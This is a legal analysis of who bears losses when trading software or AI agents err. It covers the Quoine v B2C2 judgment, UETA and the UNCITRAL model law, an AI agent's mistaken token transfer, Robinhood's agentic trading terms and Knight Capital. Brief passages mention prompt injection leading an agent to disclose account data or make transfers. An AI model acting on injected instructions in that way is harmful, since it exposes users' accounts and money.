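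In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309.2518 ether for 3,092.517116 bitcoin, an average of just under 10 bitcoin per ether. At the market rate of 0.04 bitcoin per ether, it would have received about 12.37 bitcoin. B2C2 therefore received 250 times the market value, a gain of about 3,080 bitcoin. The exchange had not checked whether its customers could pay, and it sold about 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which owned roughly 13.5.

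Boonen saw the trades the next morning and emailed Quoine at 6.15 a.m. under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took the bitcoin back from B2C2's account. B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Under Quoine's terms of use, a filled order was "irreversible". To justify cancelling the trades, Quoine relied on a risk statement it had put on its website a month earlier, which allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". All five appeal judges held that this statement had never become part of the contract, since Quoine had not told users that it changed their terms. The majority added that the statement would not have helped Quoine anyway, because it covered prices that the exchange's system had miscalculated, and B2C2's price was exactly the one Boonen had programmed.

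### What the programmer knew

Quoine's remaining argument was unilateral mistake, a mistake by only one party to a contract. Singapore law recognises two versions. At common law, the contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. Deliberately ignoring an obvious mistake counts as knowing. In equity, a more flexible body of rules, a court can set the contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and also behaved unconscionably. English courts doubt that they have this equitable power.

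The English case of *Hartog v Colin & Shields* is a simple example of the common-law version. The sellers offered hare skins at a price per pound when they meant per piece. The earlier negotiations and the practice of the trade made the mistake obvious, so the buyer could not hold them to the offer.

But a mistake about the reasons for making a contract is not enough. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer agreed to buy oats after seeing a sample, then refused them because they were new and he had wanted old ones. The court held that the trainer could escape the contract only if the farmer knew that the trainer thought the contract itself promised old oats, and not merely that he had misjudged the oats.

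Four of the five judges of the Singapore Court of Appeal likened Pulsar and Tomita to the trainer. The customers believed they would trade close to the market rate, but their orders were to buy at the best available price, and the orders were filled at that price. Their mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly. The majority said it was as if Quoine had lied to its own customers without B2C2's involvement.

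That was nearly enough to decide the case, but the majority went on to ask whose knowledge would have mattered. Both sides' programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output, so the judges traced the price back to the person who had programmed it. They asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the program, knew or ought to have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that.

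The majority looked at the whole period up to the trade, and included the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm", although people often summarise the rule as a test of what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. If Boonen had learned on 18 April that the exchange was failing, and had left his software running in order to profit, B2C2 might well have lost.

The evidence favoured Boonen. He had lowered the fallback price twice, from a very high figure to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and the trial judge accepted that his main aims were to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought a sale at that price unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. The trial judge called the design opportunistic but not sinister. The email showed only what Boonen understood after the trades. The majority thought it even helped him,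 because a man who had planned to exploit such a failure would probably not have reacted that way.

B2C2 therefore won its contract claim. The judge did not order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, because the price had risen so much by the trial that the judge thought doing so would cause Quoine substantial hardship. The judge left the amount of damages to be decided later.

The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, whom the majority quoted, had objected that it was unrealistic to expect a programmer to know of a future mistake "a la Nostradamus". The majority answered that the programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake. That is a fair reply, but it leaves an awkward incentive. An employer is safer if its programmer gives little thought to when an absurd price might be accepted, because careful thought about this creates evidence against the employer.

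### Lord Mance's reasonable trader

Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He agreed that the customers had made no mistake about a term and that the common-law defence failed, but he would have set the trades aside in equity. He asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what had happened could have thought it was anything other than the result of a major error, and Boonen's email made it clear that the answer was no.

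Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he did not accept that people who use them agree to be bound by an obvious malfunction. Quoine had been careless, but Mance did not think its errors justified giving B2C2 a windfall of perhaps millions of dollars. He pointed out that the same trades could have happened without anyone's fault if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

The majority found his kind of test artificial. The parties had chosen a method of trading in which nobody would see the terms beforehand. They had not bargained for a right to review the results, so a court that gave them one would be changing the deal.

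Mance has the better argument where the price is 250 times the market rate, since nobody could have wanted that trade. His test is much harder to apply at one and a half times the market rate on a volatile night, when every losing trader has a reason to call the trade an error. Reversing a trade can also harm the other side. Before Quoine cancelled the trades, B2C2's software had sold slightly under a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges, so the reversal left B2C2 to make up about 1,000 bitcoin that it no longer had. Mance could treat the reversal as harmless because nobody relied on those sales as a reason to let the trades stand, but such sales might be decisive in another case.

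### When no programmer chose the price

The majority's reasoning depends on the software being deterministic. The trial judge had expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that might "be said to have a mind of its own". A later Singapore article, *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, gives the name "Knowledge Issue" to the question of whose state of mind counts when an AI system makes a contract with no person involved at the time.

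Suppose a coffee wholesaler in Singapore tells an AI agent to sell 500 kilos of surplus beans, of a grade that costs S$9 a kilo, for the best price it can get. A café chain's purchasing agent has a fault in its price data and offers S$900 a kilo, and the wholesaler's agent accepts. The chain now apparently owes S$450,000 for beans worth S$4,500.

No one in this story closely resembles Boonen. The developer trained a general-purpose model, and none of its engineers wrote a rule about coffee or decided how the model should treat a bid at 100 times the market price. The vendor may have added an instruction to prefer higher bids, but that does not show that it planned to exploit mistakes. A court that looks only for a programmer with the necessary knowledge will find none, and the sale will stand however absurd the price. Low and Mik had warned of a similar result, in which anyone who contracts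 through software becomes immune from the defence.

A court could instead look at what the deployer knew, and the majority's phrase about the person running the algorithm gives it a basis for doing so. The café chain should win if the wholesaler's manager had told the agent to look for buyers who misplace a decimal point, or if she saw an alert about the S$900 bid and said nothing while the sale went through. In most cases, though, the manager will have seen nothing, so a test based on her knowledge gives the most protection to the company that supervises its agent least. The rule against shutting one's eyes helps the café chain only if she suspected something.

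The agent might have logged that the bid was probably an error. Under ordinary agency law, a principal generally counts as knowing what its agent learned while acting for it, so a court that applied this rule to software could hold that the wholesaler knew. A court that saw the agent as a mere instrument would not treat it as having any knowledge to pass on. Even then, the log would be useful evidence of what the wholesaler could have found out, which matters if the question is what it ought to have known.

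Mance's test is easier to apply to learned behaviour, because it does not require anybody to have known anything at the time. Any coffee trader would recognise S$900 a kilo as a mistake. But the test needs a market price for comparison, so it would be much less useful for a custom software project or a used machine. Mance also left open what should happen if the other party ought to have recognised the error but would not have.

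If the café chain had told its agent to pay at most S$12 a kilo, it would have another argument, one that B2C2's opponents lacked. The majority said that the parties had been content to accept what their algorithms did, at least "within the ambit of their programmed parameters". Boonen's program stayed within its parameters, but the S$900 bid would plainly have been outside the agent's. The judges did not say what happens when a program exceeds its parameters, and the wholesaler would answer that it had no way of knowing about the limit.

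### Errors under UETA and the UN model law

Section 10 of UETA, the American model state law on electronic contracts, has covered errors in automated transactions since 1999. It applies to errors in messages between the parties. Its first rule applies when the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. If only one side follows the procedure, that side can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. The hotel in the earlier example could have used this rule if the linen wholesaler had agreed to check every order against a limit on file and then skipped the check.

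The section's second rule protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another person's electronic agent. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a shop's automated ordering system can cancel the order if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must notify the shop promptly and follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and she must not have used or benefited from them. The shop cannot remove this right in its terms.

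Stern and Greenwood read the second rule as allowing customers to reverse purchases that their own AI shopping agents make by mistake, but the wording does not easily support that reading. The rule covers only a slip by a human who is dealing with someone else's software, and the drafters class an error by the electronic agent as a system error in their comments. Unless the parties agreed on a checking procedure, system errors fall under the general law of mistake. UETA therefore helps a person who mistypes an order to an AI seller, but probably not one whose own AI buyer orders 100 mugs by mistake.

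General American contract law is more generous to a mistaken party than Singapore's. As Stern and Greenwood summarise the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a party may escape a contract if it was mistaken about a basic assumption behind the contract, the mistake had a material bad effect on it, and it did not bear the risk of the mistake. It must also be true either that the other side had reason to know of the mistake or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

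Pulsar would have had a better case under these rules. Its belief that the exchange was working looks like a basic assumption, even if it was not a term, and enforcing a price 250 times too high might be unconscionable whatever Boonen knew. B2C2's best reply would have been that anyone who lets software buy at the best available price accepts the risk that this price will be bad.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed the problem more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. The Commission adopted the text in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to governments that December. The Model Law is a template and binds nobody until a legislature enacts it.

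Article 7 attributes what an automated system does to the person who uses it for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method of attribution. The user cannot avoid attribution merely because the result was unexpected. Under Article 8, however, the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. According to UNCITRAL's official guide (2025), Article 8 is aimed mainly at AI systems whose output is hard to predict, though it also covers deterministic programs.

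Article 8 is optional because some of those involved in the drafting thought existing law was sufficient and feared a special rule would interfere with it. The drafters also considered a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind when software acts for it, but left that to judges.

The café chain would have a good case under article 8. A fault in its data produced a bid that it could not reasonably have expected, and any coffee wholesaler should have realised this. The chain would not need to prove that the wholesaler behaved badly. Its case would be weaker if its agent had made wild bids before, because the chain could then reasonably have expected another.

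The result in *Quoine* is less certain. UNCITRAL's test is what a reasonable person in the other party's situation would have known, but it does not specify whether that person is watching the screen or, like Boonen, away from it at midnight. If they are watching, Pulsar wins. Article 8 also does not apply if the parties have agreed otherwise, so B2C2 could argue that everyone who joined the exchange had agreed that filled orders were final. A legislature that adopts the article would do well to settle both points.

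Businesses can settle these issues by contract without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard terms that build on the Model Law. It is a working draft, which the European Law Institute had not approved as of late May.

### Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift

In all these disputes, each side had agreed to give the other something. An agent can also send money or property to someone who has promised nothing. In February 2026 an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde, which traded cryptocurrency and posted on the social network X, gave a stranger every Lobstar token it held.

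The agent belonged to Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, who had given it access to trading software and a wallet containing $50,000 in cryptocurrency. Strangers then created the Lobstar token in its honour and gave the agent 5% of the supply. When a user on X asked for 4 SOL, a cryptocurrency, to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent tried to send a small tip in Lobstar tokens but sent more than 52 million of them.

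Estimates of those tokens' value vary. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* and the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog put it at about $250,000. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, gives $441,000, and the owner gives about $450,000. These are all paper values. According to Finance Magnates, the recipient could reportedly sell the tokens for only about $40,000 because so few people were buying them.

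The cause is also disputed. Finance Magnates reports that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent about 52,439,000, which suggests a misplaced decimal point. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the owner, who writes as pashpashpash, blames a loss of memory. He says a software error forced him to restart the agent, which erased its record of the tokens it already held. The agent then bought about $300 worth for the tip, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it all. His explanation is more convincing, because a decimal error would have matched the wallet's exact balance only by coincidence.

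### Getting a mistaken payment back

Someone who pays money by mistake can often recover it through a claim in unjust enrichment. The usual remedy is restitution, which means giving the benefit back. In Singapore, the claimant must prove that the defendant received a benefit, that it came at the claimant's expense, and that a recognised factor, such as a mistake, makes it unjust for the defendant to keep it. English law has much the same requirements.

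Quoine tried this argument too, and all five judges rejected it. The majority held that B2C2 had received the bitcoin under valid contracts, so keeping it was not unjust. A trader who wants its money back must therefore overturn the contract first, which in Singapore requires proof about what the other side knew. Someone who has simply paid too much does not have to prove that the recipient knew of the mistake. If the importer's agent in the earlier example pays the same invoice twice, the importer can usually recover the second payment, even from an innocent supplier. It probably cannot recover the £38,000 that its agent paid early, because the supplier was entitled to that money eventually.

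Pash had no contract with the stranger on X, who offered nothing in return for the tokens. But the recipient could still argue that they were a gift. By his own account, Pash had told the agent to have fun and do whatever it wanted, and it had regularly sent a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens to people who begged. The recipient could argue that by allowing the agent to make gifts, Pash had also allowed it to make foolish ones.

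Pash could answer that he expected the small gifts to continue and never meant to give away the whole balance. This would be safer than arguing that the agent made a mistake, because the mistake would be Pash's own. English courts can set aside a gift if the mistake behind it was so serious that letting the gift stand would be unjust, and a tip roughly a thousand times too large should meet that test. American and Singaporean courts might not apply the same test.

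His behaviour afterwards would not help his claim. pashpashpash writes that the agent joked publicly about the transfer, and that the attention brought in so much trading income that its wallet soon held over $300,000, but he does not mention asking for the tokens back. That does not amount to consent, but the recipient could argue from it that Pash had accepted the gift once he knew about it. The trading income should matter less, since the claim concerns what the recipient gained.

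The recipient might also rely on change of position, a defence for people who have spent or given away a benefit in good faith. Someone who asked for about $320 and received tokens worth at least $250,000 on paper must have suspected an error, though this agent was known for eccentric generosity. Mance's dissent in *Quoine* cited an English case in which a car buyer accidentally received a valuable number plate, "TAC 1", with the car. The buyer knew he had not paid for the plate and could easily have returned it, so he had to pay its value. A court could apply similar reasoning to any tokens the recipient still held when he realised what had happened.

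Collecting on a judgment would be harder than winning it. No bank can recall a transfer on a blockchain, so Pash would need to identify the person behind the account and find a court with power over them. In *Copytrack v Wall*, a 2018 case that the Singapore Court of Appeal discussed, a company accidentally sent an investor ether instead of its own, much less valuable token, and the ether then passed to third parties. The Supreme Court of British Columbia allowed the company to trace and recover ether worth about C$400,000, without deciding whether ordinary property law applied to it.

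Tracing would be less useful to Pash if the recipient had sold the tokens to buyers who knew nothing of the error, because courts generally protect such buyers. He would then have to claim money from the recipient, and they would argue over whether the recipient's benefit was the tokens' nominal value of $250,000 or more, or the $40,000 that the recipient reportedly could get for them.

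## Robinhood's accounts for AI trading agents

Lobstar Wilde traded from a cryptocurrency wallet, without a broker. Since May 2026, American investors have been able to connect an AI agent to Robinhood, an online broker with about 29 million customers, and let the agent trade for them. A customer whose agent sells the wrong shares has a contract with Robinhood and usually another with the company that supplied the agent. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer bears the loss. How well those terms would protect Robinhood in a dispute depends largely on who supplied the agent and what Robinhood knew about the customer's instruction.

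### What the agent can see and do

Robinhood (2026) launched the accounts on 27 May. The customer opens a separate "agentic" account, deposits money in it and connects an outside agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models operate other companies' software. Robinhood notifies the customer of every trade, and the customer can disconnect the agent with one tap.

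The agent can trade only in that account, but according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, it can read the account numbers, balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. A prompt injection could therefore cause the agent to disclose details of accounts in which it cannot trade.

Robinhood has changed its defaults for approving trades since the launch. In May it said that agents would preview orders with customers "when appropriate", and customers could tell an agent to trade without asking. On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which customers set up inside its own app. Customers must approve each trade these agents make unless they turn the setting off. The comparison site Finder reports that Robinhood is still introducing approvals for outside agents, so some customers cannot yet require them for the agents Robinhood knows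 least about. Agents could at first trade only shares, but Finder reports that they can now also trade options and cryptocurrency.

Robinhood is more cautious with Cortex, another of its AI assistants. Under the Cortex agreement, Robinhood does not execute a transaction until the customer has reviewed the details and tapped a confirmation button.

Customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, according to The Information. Robinhood reported over 150,000 customers with such accounts in late September, and Finder gives a later figure of about 200,000, with more than $1.6 billion in trades, or roughly $8,000 per customer. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) says agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood's announcement gives this as the number of times agents used its tools, which includes looking up a price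 or a balance, so most were probably not trades.

### The clauses that put the loss on the customer

Customers who open an account authorise outside agents to trade for them. Robinhood tells them on its product page that they "assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". It denies responsibility for losses from an agent's decisions and states that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. Customers must check that the agent is working as intended, though Robinhood also warns that the agent's strategies may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time.

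Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* is more detailed, but Robinhood wrote it for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, so the public terms may differ. An employee who turns on automatic trading accepts that the agent's trades are "final and binding", including unexpected ones. The agent can run scheduled tasks as often as once a minute, and each run can place several orders. Switching the agent off stops new orders but does not cancel those Robinhood has already received.

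The employee also takes full responsibility for any market manipulation by the agent, intended or not. That clause can settle whether Robinhood or its customer pays, but it cannot bind a regulator. Lawyers from the firm Husch Blackwell explain on LexBlog that US law defines spoofing as placing orders with the intent to cancel them, and that it is unclear who has that intent when an autonomous agent chooses the orders.

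Robinhood's limit on damages may not cover money lost on a wrongly executed order. The clause excludes indirect, consequential and similar damages, "including loss of profits, loss of data, or investment losses". A customer could argue that the money lost on such an order is a direct loss, and that the clause excludes investment losses only when they are indirect. Robinhood would reply that it named investment losses to exclude all of them. American courts often read an unclear term against the company that wrote it, which gives the customer a reasonable argument.

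Under another clause, an unhappy user's only remedy is to stop using the agent, unless Robinhood's main customer agreement provides a different one. The main agreement also prevails if the two conflict, and it may matter even more for outside agents because Robinhood's *Disclosure Library* listed no separate agreement for agentic trading in early November 2026.

Robinhood's statement that it does not monitor agents fits its own in-app agent poorly. Robinhood calls that agent a "first-party experience" in the test agreement and supplies its tools and interface, though another company supplies the model. Robinhood also logs every prompt and action, partly for compliance monitoring. Even for outside agents, it said at launch that its support staff could review "exactly what you asked the agent to do" and compare it with what the agent did. A firm can keep records without watching agents live,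 so the statements do not strictly contradict each other. A customer who sues should ask for those records first.

### An order to sell half

In a hypothetical case, a nurse in Ohio has 400 shares of a medical-device company in her agentic account. The shares trade at $50, and the company reports its results tomorrow. She has turned approvals off. Before her shift, she types, "Sell half before the results."

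Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tool calls available. The agent looks up the nurse's positions, finds that she holds 400 shares, and checks the price. Robinhood lists a separate tool for simulating the order and receiving any warnings, but this agent skips it and places an order to sell 400 shares. The broker executes the order at $50, and the nurse's phone buzzes in her locker. By the next morning the results are out and the shares trade at $60.

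She has no realistic claim against the buyer, who paid the market price on an exchange and had no reason to suspect a mistake. Even Lord Mance's test in *Quoine* would not help her, because the trade looked normal to outsiders.

A court would measure her loss by comparing her account with what it would have held after the right order. The agent's order left her with $20,000 in cash, while the right order would have left her with $10,000 and 200 shares, so her loss depends on the share price.

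| Share price next morning | Account after selling half | Account after selling everything | Result of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $22,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 loss |
| $50 | $20,000 | $20,000 | No difference |
| $40 | $18,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 gain |

At $60, she has lost $2,000. The 400 shares rose by $4,000 in total, but she meant to sell half of them anyway. She might add to her loss any extra tax from selling the other 200 shares early.

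She also cannot wait for the price to rise and then claim the difference. In *Galigher v. Jones* (1889), the US Supreme Court measured a customer's loss on wrongly sold stock by its highest price within a reasonable time after he learned of the sale, since he could have bought replacement shares by then. If the nurse reads the notification tonight and the shares reach $80 in three months, a court would probably not award her $6,000.

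The cause of the error matters as much as the amount. If Robinhood's tool had wrongly reported 800 shares, the agent would have correctly calculated half as 400 and sold everything she had. The order and the loss would be the same, but the fault would be in Robinhood's data. The record of tool calls would show which error occurred.

### Whether the trade was unauthorised

The agent had no actual authority to sell the second 200 shares, because no reasonable assistant would take "half" to mean "all".

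Even so, she is probably bound by the trade. She opened the account, connected the agent and let it trade without asking her. Those acts gave Robinhood good reason to treat the agent's orders as hers, which is enough for apparent authority.

She would have a better case if Robinhood had known what she asked for. If she uses an outside agent, she types her instructions to an AI company, and Robinhood may receive only an order for 400 shares. If the words "sell half" reached Robinhood's systems with the order, she could argue that Robinhood had notice of the mistake, as the hotel could argue against the linen wholesaler. The argument is stronger for the in-app agent, because she typed the instruction into Robinhood's own product. Robinhood would answer that it never promised to compare each order with the customer's conversation with the agent.

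She should complain promptly, because American courts have often found that a customer who receives confirmation of a trade and doesn't object has ratified it. If she waits to see whether the shares fall back below $50, she is gambling at the broker's expense, and an arbitrator is unlikely to be sympathetic. She should also not rely on complaining to the agent. Robinhood warned its testers that the agent does not log complaints or pass them on, so a complaint made that way might not count.

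### Claims against the broker, the vendor and the developer

If the nurse used an outside agent, her contract claim against Robinhood is weak because the broker had to execute the orders it received and did so. A negligence claim is also unlikely to succeed, because brokers owe limited duties to customers who make their own investment decisions. In *de Kwiatkowski v. Bear Stearns* (2002), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, applying New York law, overturned a $111.5 million verdict for a currency speculator, holding that his broker had no continuing duty to advise or warn him. Customers sell entire holdings every day, and a sale of 400 shares does not look unusual by itself, which would weaken an argument that Robinhood should have queried the order that emptied her account.

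Her case would be much stronger if Robinhood's tool had reported the wrong number of shares. She would be complaining about the broker's own service, so its statement that it does not supervise outside agents would be irrelevant. Robinhood could still rely on any term that disclaims responsibility for the accuracy of its data.

Robinhood is both broker and vendor when a customer uses its in-app agent. The nurse's best contract claim is probably that she told Robinhood to sell 200 shares and its product sold 400. In the test agreement, Robinhood states that the model's developer, not Robinhood, generates the agent's output. This accurately describes how the software works, but a customer who pays a company for a service can usually hold that company responsible even if a supplier caused the failure. Robinhood has a stronger defence in the clauses that make the customer responsible for the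 agent's mistakes.

If she used an outside agent, the vendor is the obvious defendant, since its product misread a plain instruction. Her claim depends mostly on her contract with the vendor. Like the hotel, she will probably face a disclaimer, and a liability cap may leave her with very little even if she wins. To win in negligence, she must also prove that the vendor was careless, and one wrong order does not prove that. She would have a much stronger case if the vendor released the agent even though tests had shown that it regularly confused "half" and "all".

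The model's developer may also be the vendor that sells the product. Someone who connects ChatGPT to Robinhood, for example, deals directly with OpenAI, which does both. But a customer who uses the coding program Cursor may be running a model from a company she has no contract with, and the in-app agent's user is in a similar position because Robinhood has its own agreement with the developer. A customer who has no contract with the developer would have to sue it in negligence for pure economic loss, which American courts, like English ones, seldom allow between strangers. Many US states also restrict negligence claims for financial losses that the parties' contract already covers, which can block her negligence claim against the vendor.

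If she proved negligence, most states would reduce her damages for her own share of the fault, because she turned off a setting that would have shown her an order for 400 shares. A customer whose outside agent had no approval setting would have a stronger argument against a reduction, although she could have chosen not to connect the agent. A customer who left approvals on and tapped "approve" without reading the number would probably recover nothing.

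### Consumer protection for payments

US law protects consumers from unauthorised payments more generously than it protects investors from unwanted trades. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, often limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days. The rule does not cover buying or selling securities through a regulated broker, so the nurse cannot use it, but it could apply if she let an agent pay bills from her bank account.

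Even then, Regulation E would rarely help. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, a consumer who gives a relative access is fully liable if the relative exceeds the authority given.

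A consumer probably cannot treat her AI agent's transfer as unauthorised just because the agent is not a person. If the agent is her tool, she made the transfer herself, and if the law instead treats the vendor as the person who made it, she gave the vendor access. Prompt injection is a harder case. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised when a thief obtained the means of access by fraud, which would cover an agent tricked into revealing a password that the thief then uses. That rule is less likely to cover an agent tricked into making the transfer itself, because the consumer gave the agent access.

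Robinhood launched an Agentic Credit Card alongside the trading accounts. According to its *Agentic Credit Card* page, the agent gets the number of a virtual card, and the customer either approves each purchase or sets a monthly limit. Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Use is unauthorised if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. Fortune (2026) noted at the launch that the industry had not yet settled who is responsible for failed and fraudulent purchases.

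One of Robinhood's examples is an agent told to buy a dog toy for no more than $30. If it spends $300, the customer will probably fail to show that the purchase was unauthorised, because she gave the agent a working card number and the shop had no reason to doubt the agent's authority. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), the Second Circuit held a company liable for about $89,000 of fuel after it let a pilot use its card for certain flights and he used it for others. The company had given him apparent authority by handing over the card. The customer's claim is also weaker unless she returns the toy, because keeping it counts as a benefit to her.

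The two regulations would give different results if the agent had sent the shop the $30 limit with the order. The shop could then hardly claim that the agent appeared to have authority to spend $300, so Regulation Z might protect the cardholder. She would still be liable under Regulation E because she gave the agent access and had not told her bank to stop it.

Coastal Community Bank's *Robinhood Gold Visa® Cardholder Agreement* (2025) makes cardholders pay for purchases by people they have allowed to use the card, even when those people exceed their authorisation. The clause cannot raise the $50 cap set by federal law, so it works only where the user had at least apparent authority. It also refers to "people", which may not cover software, though the bank could argue that an AI agent's purchase is the cardholder's own.

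Robinhood's page for the agentic card makes the customer solely responsible for transactions "pursuant to" her instructions. If her agent bought a $300 toy despite a $30 limit, she could argue that the purchase was not pursuant to her instructions. She would still have to overcome the agreement with the bank and the cases on apparent authority.

### Whether the terms should bind ordinary investors

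There is a good case for enforcing Robinhood's terms when the customer brings her own agent. She chose it, decided how much money to risk and let it trade without asking her. Robinhood cannot easily test every agent customers might connect. If it had to refund mistakes, customers would have an incentive to report only the ones that lost them money. A nurse whose shares fell to $40 would keep the $2,000 that the same error saved her. Other customers would eventually pay for the refunds through higher charges.

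However, customers cannot negotiate the terms, and few can judge how often an agent will misread their instructions. Robinhood can see errors across all its accounts and could, for example, require confirmation before any agent sells an entire holding. It also earns more when customers trade more. Its advertising promotes agents that look for opportunities "while you sleep", but its terms make customers responsible for monitoring them. Similarly, Robinhood suggested in its launch announcement that small businesses could use the credit card to order supplies, but the bank's 2025 agreement states that the card is not designed for business use.

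American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable consumer contract, but unconscionability is hard to show when the customer was clearly warned about a risky product they did not need. Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 voids any term that waives compliance with the Act or with the rules of the securities regulators, so Robinhood cannot contract out of whatever duties those rules impose. Robinhood can still decline to cover customers' losses from an outside agent's mistakes. Its terms seem fair when applied to those losses, but much less fair when applied to errors in Robinhood's own data or to an in-app agent that Robinhood assembled and promoted to beginners.

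Which duties the rules do impose is unsettled. The Husch Blackwell lawyers ask whether an agent that recommends or makes trades is giving investment advice under US law and, if so, whether the adviser is the developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the tool. An investment adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty that it cannot fully disclaim. Roberts reports Robinhood's view that hosting agents is not advice and that using one is like asking the internet or a friend. The comparison works for suggestions, but a friend cannot normally place the order. Whether the agent gives advice matters less to the nurse, who decided for herself to sell half, than to a customer whose agent picked the shares.

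Finder reports that FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, named agents acting without human validation as an emerging risk in its 2026 oversight report. In June, House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman asked the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission how the agency oversees trading by AI agents, and requested an answer by 31 July. At the end of September, Roberts still described liability as unclear.

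Individual disputes may not do much to clarify who is liable. The test agreement requires arbitration under the main customer agreement, and customers' claims against American brokers normally go to arbitrators appointed through FINRA. One arbitrator usually decides a claim as small as $2,000 on the documents alone. FINRA publishes the awards, but arbitrators generally give reasons only if both sides ask for them, and an award does not bind later arbitrators.

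## Knight Capital, Tyndaris v VWM and the duties of professional traders

A customer who lets an agent trade on Robinhood mostly risks her own money, but a professional firm also has duties to other people. Regulators require a broker to control the orders it sends to an exchange, and an investment manager usually owes its clients reasonable care and skill in addition to whatever it promised them. Two older disputes show how these duties apply to trading software, although neither involved a present-day AI agent. Knight Capital's software followed fixed rules, and the 2017 system in *Tyndaris v VWM* predicted market sentiment from news and social media.

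### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital Americas was a New Jersey broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, while trying to fill 212 small customer orders, it traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. It lost over $460 million on the resulting positions, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

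The fault began years earlier. Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature, Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded so that it would stop once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counting function elsewhere in the router and did not test Power Peg again. If anyone switched Power Peg back on, it would keep trading after the order was filled.

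In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders. It was meant to replace the older Power Peg code and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

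When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which sent millions of orders to the exchanges. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not send that information to the router.

Knight could have caught the fault before trading began. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw large positions building up but could not quickly identify the source. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

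When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which meant it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them. Nobody had authorised these trades, but Knight had little prospect of escaping them by pleading mistake, as Quoine had tried to do. The other traders had dealt with anonymous orders on an exchange, and most had no reason to suspect an error.

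### The controls Knight lacked

The SEC had adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for themselves, trade for customers or let customers send their own orders under the broker's identifier. A broker must have automatic controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, are plainly wrong in price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

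Knight had controls at earlier stages, but few at the router, the last system that orders passed through before reaching the market. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, and had no procedure for shutting the router down when it behaved abnormally. One control blocked orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market price, but it did not apply to the 212 orders, which Knight had received before the opening.

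The firm's limits on its total exposure were also ineffective. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Its main monitoring tool depended on a person watching a screen that did not display the limits, and the tool lagged when trading was heavy.

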